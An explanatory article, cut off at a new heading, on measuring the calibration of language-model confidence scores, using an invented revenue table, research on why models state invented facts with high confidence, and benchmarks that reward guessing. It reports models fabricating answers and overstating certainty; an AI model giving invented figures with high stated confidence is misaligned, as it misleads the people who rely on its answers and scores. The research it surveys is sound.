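# Confidence scores from language models: how to measure their calibration, and why invented and real facts can carry the same certainty

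## What a confidence score claims

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that a particular answer is correct. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply one with every answer. People usually use these scores to save labour. For example, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a system that acts on every answer whose score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review.

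The following example is made up, and so are the companies in it. An analyst gives a language model a list of 1,000 companies and asks for the latest annual revenue of each, with a further column headed "confidence". For some companies the analyst attaches an annual report. For the others the model receives only the name. The model fills every row, and three of the rows look like this:

| Company | Latest annual revenue | Confidence |
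|---|---|---|
| Quillmark Foods | $412.6 million | 0.95 |
| Ferrow Valves | $48.2 million | 0.95 |
| Ostrand Pumps | $7.9 million | 0.95 |

Read literally, the score of 0.95 beside Ferrow Valves means there is a 95% chance that Ferrow's latest annual revenue is $48.2 million. Following an argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) express such a probability as a price in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Anyone who holds this probability should regard 95 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the figure is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the analyst repeats the request and gets $61 million, again with a score of 0.95, the two scores cannot both be probabilities, because Ferrow has only one latest annual revenue and the probabilities of different figures cannot add up to more than 1.

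The claim also depends on a rule for what counts as correct. When Alves and Vermeersch grade short answers about a passage of text, they accept an answer that contains the reference answer or closely matches its wording. A revenue column needs a stricter rule, since $48.2 million and $482 million look similar as text. In the example, a figure counts as correct if it is within 1% of the revenue in the company's most recent published annual accounts. If the tolerance were 10%, more rows would count as correct, and the same scores would be better or worse calibrated without any change in the model.

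### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, numbers or symbols. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*). The set of possible tokens is fixed in advance and, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of members.

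When the model reaches Ferrow's row, the text so far ends with the company's name and a dollar sign. The next token might be "48" with a probability of 0.2 or "50" with a probability of 0.1, with the remainder spread thinly over all other tokens. If the model draws "48", it adds that token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the result. It can then add a decimal point, a "2" and the word "million" in the same way. Because the model draws each token at random, another run can produce a different figure.

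All of these probabilities measure how likely a text is to continue in a particular way. They don't measure whether Ferrow's accounts show $48.2 million, and a very likely continuation can be false. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes high probability as meaning "typical, not correct". The remark is about grammar, since an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability, but it applies equally to facts. Alves and Vermeersch conclude that no quantity produced during generation is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

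Repeating the question does not remove the difficulty. Matta and colleagues distinguish the probability that a model produces an answer from the probability that the answer is correct, and note that treating the two as equal requires an assumption. The temperature setting, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, shows why that assumption might fail. If the analyst lowers the temperature far enough, the model will write $48.2 million on practically every run, although the change adds no information about Ferrow Valves.

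The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model. A base language model can predict text but has had no further training. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by training it further on selected data and partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they don't.

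Post-training changes the probabilities of tokens, including those in a confidence score. The model produced the "0.95" in the analyst's table by sampling tokens, just as it produced "48.2 million", and nothing in that process guarantees that the score matches how often such figures are right.

Researchers have therefore tried several quantities as confidence scores:

- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out as text when asked (papers call it "verbalized confidence").
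- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.
- An agreement score is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with one another.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state.
- A judge score is the grade that a separate call to a model gives to the answer.

The analyst's column holds stated confidence. The kind of score people use often depends on their access to the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that need a model's token probabilities or internal states from methods that use only the generated text. Any score offered as the probability of a correct answer has to meet the same tests, regardless of its kind.

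### Where a figure comes from, and whether it is right

The three figures in the extract have different origins, which the analyst cannot see. Quillmark's $412.6 million is a recalled value, which the model reproduced from training data that included news reports of the company's results. Ostrand's $7.9 million is an extracted value, copied from the annual report the analyst attached. Ferrow's $48.2 million is an invented value. Neither the training data nor any attached document contained Ferrow's revenue, and the model filled the row with a plausible figure for a valve maker.

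A figure's origin does not determine whether it is correct. Quillmark may have published new accounts after the model's training data ended, in which case the recalled figure matches its source but is the wrong answer to the analyst's question. The model may have copied Ostrand's figure from the previous year's column. The invented figure for Ferrow may also be correct by luck, since it would fall within the 1% tolerance if the company's revenue were $48.0 million.

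Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, illustrate both mismatches with the Olympic Games. Asked for the latest Summer Olympics, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, which agrees with its training data but has been wrong since the 2024 Paris Games. In the opposite case, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to that document. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document. This second mismatch also occurs when models summarise documents, and *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) has a separate category for names and other details that are correct but cannot be inferred from the source document.

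The common word for such output, "hallucination", blurs the distinction because writers use it in both senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, a kind of error, but notes that it is also commonly defined by origin, as output without grounds in the training data or the prompt. Bang and colleagues argue for defining hallucination by origin and using "factuality" for correctness against the outside world, because the two problems have different remedies. Abstention (declining to answer or leaving a field empty) prevents invented values but adds no knowledge. Supplying newer documents can correct an outdated answer.

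They add that an outside standard of truth can be hard to define, whereas the model's own sources give a standard for hallucination. For company revenues, the reverse is nearly true in practice. The analyst can look up Ferrow's accounts, if Ferrow publishes any, but cannot search a commercial model's training data for the origin of a figure. Calibration is defined in terms of correctness, which an outsider can check.

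### Calibration and discrimination

When a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for tomorrow, tomorrow's weather alone cannot prove the forecaster wrong, because 80% is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. To test the forecaster, we need to count how often it rained across many days given an 80% chance. The forecasts are calibrated if it rained on 80% of those days, on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and so on for every number the forecaster uses.

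A confidence score is calibrated in the same sense if 80% of all answers scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other score. If 600 rows of the analyst's table carry a calibrated score of 0.95, about 570 of those figures are correct and about 30 are wrong. One wrong figure among the 600 is therefore no evidence against the score, but 200 would be.

Discrimination is separate from calibration and measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated score may not discriminate at all. If 630 of the 1,000 revenue figures are correct and the model writes 0.63 in every row, the score is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 63% of the answers with that score are correct. But the score can't help an analyst choose which rows to check. If the analyst has time for 400 rows and picks them at random, they will contain about 148 of the 370 errors, leaving about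 222 in the table. Matta and colleagues use a constant score like this to argue that calibration is not a sufficient test.

Now the same 630 figures are correct, but the scores vary. The model writes 0.95 in 600 rows, of which 570 are correct, and 0.15 in the other 400, of which 60 are correct. These scores are perfectly calibrated too. This time the analyst checks the 400 rows marked 0.15 and finds 340 errors, which leaves 30 in the rows marked 0.95.

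A score can also rank well but be badly calibrated. If each of the 630 correct figures had a score of 0.99 and each of the 370 wrong ones had 0.98, the ranking would be perfect, but anyone who read the scores as probabilities would expect about 14 errors instead of 370. This fault is much easier to fix than a constant score. After checking some rows, the analyst would notice that every figure scored 0.98 was wrong and could replace that score with a lower one. If every figure scored 0.63, converting the scores couldn't separate the correct figures from the wrong ones, because all 1,000 would get the same new score. More generally, Alves and Vermeersch point out that a correction that preserves the order of the scores can improve calibration but not ranking.

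Calibration is also limited because it depends on the set of questions as well as on the score. If half of the 1,000 companies are large and listed on a stock exchange, with 450 of 500 figures correct, and half are small and private, with 180 of 500 correct, a score of 0.63 is still exactly right over the whole table. But it is 27 percentage points too low for the listed companies and 27 points too high for the private ones. If the analyst passes only the private half on to a colleague, the scores the colleague receives are badly overconfident. Matta and colleagues consider the extreme case of only the questions that a model gets wrong, where every score above zero is too high.

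None of these comparisons depends on where a figure came from, so a calibrated score need not reveal its origin. For example, two tables might each have 100 rows with a score of 0.80, of which 80 are correct. In the first table, the 80 correct figures might come from attached reports, while the other 20 are invented and wrong. In the second, all 100 figures might be recalled, with 80 still current and 20 superseded by newer accounts. The score is equally well calibrated in both tables, although newer accounts would correct the outdated figures and there may be no published accounts behind the invented ones.

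A score that discriminates well between correct and incorrect answers would give only indirect evidence of whether a figure was invented or recalled. Only a narrow range of values is correct for a company's revenue, so most invented figures will be wrong and the score will rank them near the bottom. But it will also rank outdated recalled figures there, and if Ferrow's revenue is $48.0 million, an invented figure of $48.2 million should rank near the top.

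## Why a model states an invented value as if it knew it

Ferrow Valves' revenue was not in the model's training data, yet the model wrote $48.2 million in the same form and with the same confidence score as the figure it recalled for Quillmark Foods. This happens partly because of the statistics of training text and partly because of grading that rewards guesses. There is also evidence that an internal mechanism responds to a familiar name even when the model has not learned the fact in question.

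### Facts that follow no pattern

Language models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, because spelling and punctuation follow rules that recur throughout the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts such as birthdays arbitrary, because they follow no rule and can't be inferred from the rest of the training text if they are missing from it. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never processed that comparison.

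A company's revenue is mostly arbitrary in this sense. If the training text says that Ferrow makes valves and employs 200 people, the model can rule out $5 billion but has no basis for choosing between $48.2 million and $61 million.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model would get arbitrary facts wrong even if its training text contained no errors. They relate writing a statement to a seemingly easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. For example, a test could consist of statements about people's birthdays, half of them true and drawn from the same source as the training text, and half false and picked at random. Any language model can take this test by accepting a statement if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and rejecting it otherwise.

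When the training text often mentions a person's birthday, the model puts nearly all of its probability on the right date, so it accepts the true statement and rejects the false ones. When the text never mentions the birthday, the model can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. It then rejects every date, true or false, and so gets half of the test wrong. If it has to write the birthday itself, it gets the date wrong 364 times out of 365.

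The general relationship is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a wrong answer, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid responses to a question, and |E| is the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. It is zero for the person whose birthday isn't in that text, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 99.7%.

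The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test, where twice the misclassification rate equals the share of true statements that the model rejects plus the share of false statements that it accepts. Both kinds of mistake lead the model to write false statements. The model accepts a false date only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, so if it accepts a tenth of the false dates, it must write one of them at least a tenth of the time. It rejects true statements when it gives them a low probability. If low-probability statements are as common in the model's output as in the training text, they make up the same share of its output as the share of true statements it rejects. Almost all of these low-probability statements will be wrong, because two valid responses with a probability of at most 1/364 each add up to at most 2/364.

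Nobody can easily observe the misclassification rate for every fact in a large body of text, so Kalai and colleagues replace it with something countable. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, leaving aside examples that say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. If the right answers are random and independent of one another, then with a probability of at least 99% every learning method satisfies:

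error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The minimum error rate is further below the share of singletons when there is less data. With 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons, the term with N subtracts about 1.5 percentage points and the term with |E| about half a point, so the minimum error rate is 18% if δ is zero. With one million statements and the same 20% share of singletons, the term with N subtracts almost 12 points, and the minimum is below 8%.

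Facts mentioned only once determine the error rate because they indicate how much is missing from the training data, even though a model could memorise them. Suppose we remove one birthday statement at random from the data. There is a 20% chance that it was the only statement about that person's birthday, in which case the remaining data don't contain the answer. The singleton rate therefore estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that the training data lack, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The proof includes a learning method that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and picks a random date whenever it answers for anyone else. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, and all of its errors concern people whose birthdays were absent from the data.

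The error rate in the formula is an average over questions weighted by how often they come up in the training data, so questions about famous people count for more. Filling in a table of small private companies requires facts missing from that data far more often, so the average understates the risk. The argument also doesn't explain errors about facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually appear in many places, and suggest that invented references must therefore have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. The same applies to wrong revenue figures for well-known companies, whose results appear in many news reports.

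### What a single answer hides

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Any one of these answers looks like a recalled fact. Only the three together suggest that the model had no particular date to recall and was drawing from a wide range of possible ones. If a model spread its probability evenly over the year, three draws would give three different dates about 99% of the time. Its uncertainty would be clear from the probabilities, since each date would have only a 1/365 chance, but someone reading the analyst's table, which has one draw per row, would see only a definite date.

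This test is an anecdote about one question and one model, and a model can also repeat the same invented figure every time.

In written text, a definite answer is rarely followed by a retraction. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model is unlikely to continue a sentence with something like "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text doesn't contain such retractions. Once the model has written "$48.2 million" in Ferrow's row, the most typical continuation is text that would follow a known figure, such as a high confidence score in the next column.

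### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The calibration term in the singleton bound, δ, compares the share of the model's own output to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| with the share of the training text that it puts above the same threshold. If the two shares are equal, δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which gives the same probability to every possible text meets this condition without having learned anything. The bound does not concern stated confidence scores, such as the 0.95 in the analyst's table.

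They expect δ, the gap between how often high-probability statements appear in the model's output and in the training text, to be small in base models. Pre-training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the training text. If the model's output contained too few high-probability statements compared with that text, scaling up the probability of all such statements would improve the fit, so training would tend to make that change. If it contained too many, training would tend to scale their probability down.

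Some systems can avoid inventing values despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it fails the calibration condition badly because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a finished product can avoid them by abstaining.

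The database program shows how much the two meanings differ. If the database were correct and the program attached a score of 1 to each answer it gave, those scores would be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters to the analyst. So a developer does not have to accept invented values to get calibrated confidence scores.

The bound covers only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues also discuss falsehoods that a model copies from its training text, and tasks that a model handles badly. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is only one.

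### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to leave Ferrow's row empty, and developers do train models to decline some questions. But they also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses a random date for each of 3,650 unknown birthdays would score ten points on average, compared with zero if it abstained.

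In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two public leaderboards, to find out how common this rule is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair response that contains factual errors. The ten are only a sample of prominent benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues note that one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection with some tests that do reward "I don't know".

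Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect in a post for OpenAI, using two of the company's models. They use results from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others.

| SimpleQA result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
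| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct among answers given | 46% | 24% |

Ranked by share of correct answers, o4-mini is slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini. In a table of 1,000 rows, at the same rates, it would supply 20 more correct values and 490 more wrong ones. Deducting one twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty, and the confidence threshold it implies, in each benchmark question.

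The comparison shows that developers can make a model abstain far more often while losing few correct answers, but it does not isolate the effect of grading, because the two models differ in many other ways. More than half of the answers that gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were still wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, of the company's earlier models, o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. The o1 models spend more time reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI suggests that this may help a model recognise that it doesn't know an answer.

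The case against right-or-wrong grading is mainly an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues do not report an experiment that trains two otherwise identical models under different grading rules, which would strengthen the case. There is some evidence that the choice of training examples affects how often a model declines to answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected examples) on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of which ask about invented concepts. One method, Recall Rewrite, produced models that declined a substantially larger share of the unanswerable questions. These models also declined most often in a separate test of factual accuracy, so some of the gain may come from declining more often in general.

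### Post-training and calibration

Post-training may also affect how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts group GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave them, and show how often each group was correct. Probability and accuracy matched closely before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that works by reward, and much less well afterwards.

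These charts are now mainly of historical interest. They describe one model from 2023 and show the probability of a single letter, A to D. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration in free text, where a model can express the same fact in many ways. The charts also show token probability, while the analyst's column holds stated confidence.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 every published accuracy score on it was below 30% and most models had a calibration error above 70%. A large error is easy to produce on questions this hard. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always gives a confidence score of 0.95 is off by 75 percentage points. The figures show severe overconfidence on questions near the limit of what models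 could then answer, but not how much post-training contributed, because they don't compare the same model before and after it.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

A model trained to decline when it lacks an answer must have something inside it that separates the questions it should answer from the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They first gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, so that it behaved like a base model, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and answered that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

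The researchers study how the model arrives at such a response by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as a sport or a first name. They build an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and use it to trace which features strengthen or suppress others. They then change the strength of particular features in the original model to check whether its answers change as predicted.

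The traces suggest that the model declines by default in a chat. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text has the form of a conversation with an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. With Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses this group, so the model declines. With Michael Jordan, features connected to the basketball player activate another group, for known entities and known answers, which suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

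When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the fact the user wants. The researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-entity features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, but it invented an answer once the researchers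 strengthened the known-entity features.

Ferrow Valves could be a similar case. Suppose the training text included the company's name in supplier directories and lists of trade-fair exhibitors, but never with a revenue figure. The model might then respond to the name as familiar and produce a typical revenue for a valve maker instead of declining to answer. For a company whose name never appeared in the training text, the model might leave the field empty. If so, it would be more likely to invent a figure for a partly familiar company than for an unknown one.

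Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish cases in which it succeeded. Some interventions also had unexpected results. For example, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

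### How far other researchers have repeated the finding

The Anthropic study built on earlier work with smaller models whose internal states outsiders can inspect. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and "unknown" if every answer was wrong, and discarded the rest. In each model they found one feature active almost only for known entities and another active almost only for unknown ones. These features were already present in the base model and influenced whether the chat version declined to answer, which suggests that post-training reused something the model had learned from text.

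They tested this influence on 100 questions about unknown entities. In the smaller Gemma 2, which has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every question, and removing its influence made the model decline far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

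An entity could be labeled "known" because the model got two facts about it right, even if the model had the rest wrong. A feature that tracks this label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned any other particular fact about the entity, such as last year's revenue.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a more recent preprint, repeats part of the finding in other models and shows that many of them never decline to answer. The study tested twelve models from four families on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented names. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish real names from invented ones before the model began to answer. In the largest model of each family, the probe gave a real entity a higher familiarity score than an invented one between 86% and 93% of the time. Some of this may reflect spelling,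 since a classifier that used only the spelling of the names managed 79%.

Most of the models made no visible use of the distinction between real and invented names. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, and three of the four models never declined to answer. One of them, Qwen3-14B, gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities, although its internal state separated real names from invented ones quite well. Only Gemma-4-12B declined, in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones. It declined more than half the time for people but only 3% of the time for cities, so a model's caution about biographies may not extend to other subjects, such as company accounts.

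Lowering the internal familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B raised the share of well-known athletes for whom the model declined to answer from 24% to 100%. Raising the signal cut the share of obscure and invented athletes for whom it declined from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies. The experiment used one model and only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka acknowledges that it does not prove that the model relies on this signal when nobody alters it.

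Models differ in a similar way across a larger set of names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well language models recognise particular people and projects. It finds one group of models that often decline when a name is unfamiliar and another that always produce a confident biography. An analyst using a model from the second group would get a revenue figure for every company, including companies that don't exist.

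The interventions described here cover five models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of them among the strongest of 2026. They concern people, places, films, songs and research papers. Extending the results to company revenues is an inference, although nothing in the mechanism seems specific to the subjects tested.

There is also direct evidence against relying on familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the study that preceded Brzezinka's preprint, finds that the signal gives similar readings for obscure real names and invented ones, and warns against using it to detect false statements about familiar names. People can make the same mistake when they write instructions for a model. The benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026) tells models to answer in detail if they recognise the entity, and to say that they cannot answer if they don't know it well enough. Similar wording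 for company names would not cover the case where a model recognises Ferrow but has never learned its revenue. An instruction to leave the field empty unless the model knows the revenue itself describes the right condition, but DeepSeek-V3 still guessed when it was given that kind of instruction about a birthday.

A model may report that it knows an entity even when its internal state separates known from unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model favoured "yes" even for entities about which it had answered every question wrongly. Strengthening the known-entity feature shifted the probabilities only slightly further towards "yes". A yes-or-no answer from a small model differs from a score of 0.95 from a current one, but both are text that the model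 writes about its own knowledge.

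## Choosing a confidence score, and what each kind reads

An analyst who has only text access to a model, as through a chat service, can use its stated confidence. With more access to the model, or a budget for repeated questions, the analyst could use a different score. Each kind of score measures something different, and an invented value can score high on any of them.

Studies that compare the scores mostly use two metrics. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers group answers with similar scores, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0.20 means the scores are off by 20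 percentage points on average.

### Stated confidence

To obtain stated confidence, the analyst asks for a number along with the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt from 2023 that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. A version for the revenue table might read:

> Give the latest annual revenue of the company below in US dollars. Then give the probability, from 0.00 to 1.00, that your figure is within 1% of the revenue in the company's most recent published annual accounts. If you do not know this company's revenue, leave both fields empty.

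The method works with any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens to each row. But a program has to find the number in the reply, and it may fail to. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models with five versions of each question. With one version, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence score in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test. With three of the other versions, the share ranged from 29% to 100% across tests. If an analyst drops the unreadable rows, any calibration figure describes only the remaining ones.

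A stated score depends on which digits the model is likely to write next. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a variant that fixes the text "0." and averages the values of the ten digits that could follow, weighted by the model's probability for each. It counts a 9 as 0.95, an 8 as 0.85 and so on. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.89. Two answers that both state 0.9 can therefore have different averages. This variant needs access to token probabilities.

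The confidence scores that small models write can be almost useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B model 1,000 trivia questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The model gave 97.7% of its answers a score at or near the maximum, but only 57.2% were correct, and the scores had an AUROC of 0.554. The model's token probabilities were more informative. A score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

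Stated confidence ranked answers much better in a test of two more capable models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence score in the same reply. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. However, the test had only 99 trivia questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight, so a few different errors could change the result considerably. The automatic grader also marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong, which the researchers corrected after checking by hand. Grading errors like these can make a model look overconfident, because a confident correct answer is counted as a confident wrong one.

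In longer text, the same study found a smaller difference between the scores of true and false statements. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people, each with a confidence score. Claims that Wikipedia supported averaged 0.92, and the five it contradicted averaged 0.83. Most of those five would pass a threshold of 0.8 or come close to it.

Strong models also differ in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than a random guesser with calibrated confidence would have. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

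The wording of the request affects the score even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, once with a paraphrased question and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rephrasing the request would move 40 to 90 rows in a table of 1,000 revenues across the threshold.

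An invented value can get a high stated score because it looks plausible. Kim and Kang tested this by replacing a model's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then having the first model write only the probability. Stated confidence barely separated the correct answers from these wrong ones. A revenue of $48.2 million is plausible for a valve maker, and nothing in Ferrow's row conflicts with it.

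### Token probability

Software that runs a language model can return the probability of each token along with the text, with almost no extra computation. Some commercial services do not offer this. The probabilities below are invented, like the companies, and are for a model that writes each revenue as four tokens.

| Figure | Whole number | Decimal point | Decimal digit | "million" | Product | Geometric mean |
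|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillmark, 412.6 million | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Ferrow, 48.2 million | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The product is the probability that the model writes exactly these tokens. It shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a way to compare outputs of different lengths. Other researchers use only the first token's probability, which is 0.90 for Quillmark and 0.20 for Ferrow.

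Ferrow's figure therefore has a token score of 0.05, 0.20 or 0.48, depending on the formula, and none of these is the probability that its revenue is $48.2 million. The geometric mean can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If "48" had a probability of 0.2 and the other three tokens each had a probability of 1, the mean would still be 0.67.

In this example, Ferrow's invented figure gets a low token score because the model spread its probability over many possible revenues. An invented figure gets a high score when the model concentrates its probability on one value for some reason other than recall. If a larger valve maker with a similar name had revenue of $48.2 million and appeared often in the training text, the model might write that figure for Ferrow with the same probabilities as a recalled one.

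The probability of a statement also depends on how common its words are and how it is phrased. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried to remove these effects by measuring the probability of the same statement twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of false ones. A rare company name lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels in the comparison. The score is

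σ(log q₁ − log q₀ + α)

where q₁ and q₀ are the two probabilities, adjusted for length, α reflects how common true statements are to begin with, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the average log-probability per token is −2.10 after the factual description and −2.30 after the other, and true and false statements are equally common, the score is σ(0.20), or about 0.55.

On several thousand true and false English statements, this score had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with about 0.72 for the plain probability of the text. In Thai, its AUROC was only 0.60. The method tests complete statements, so the analyst would first have to turn each row into a sentence.

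Software can also compute token probabilities for an existing answer by placing it after a chosen text, but the probabilities depend heavily on that text. Kim and Kang measured them after different prompts, using answers from five open models to four sets of questions. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had produced the answers, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. The answers and their correctness were the same in both cases. An analyst using token probabilities should therefore save them when the model writes the table.

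### Asking the model whether its answer is true

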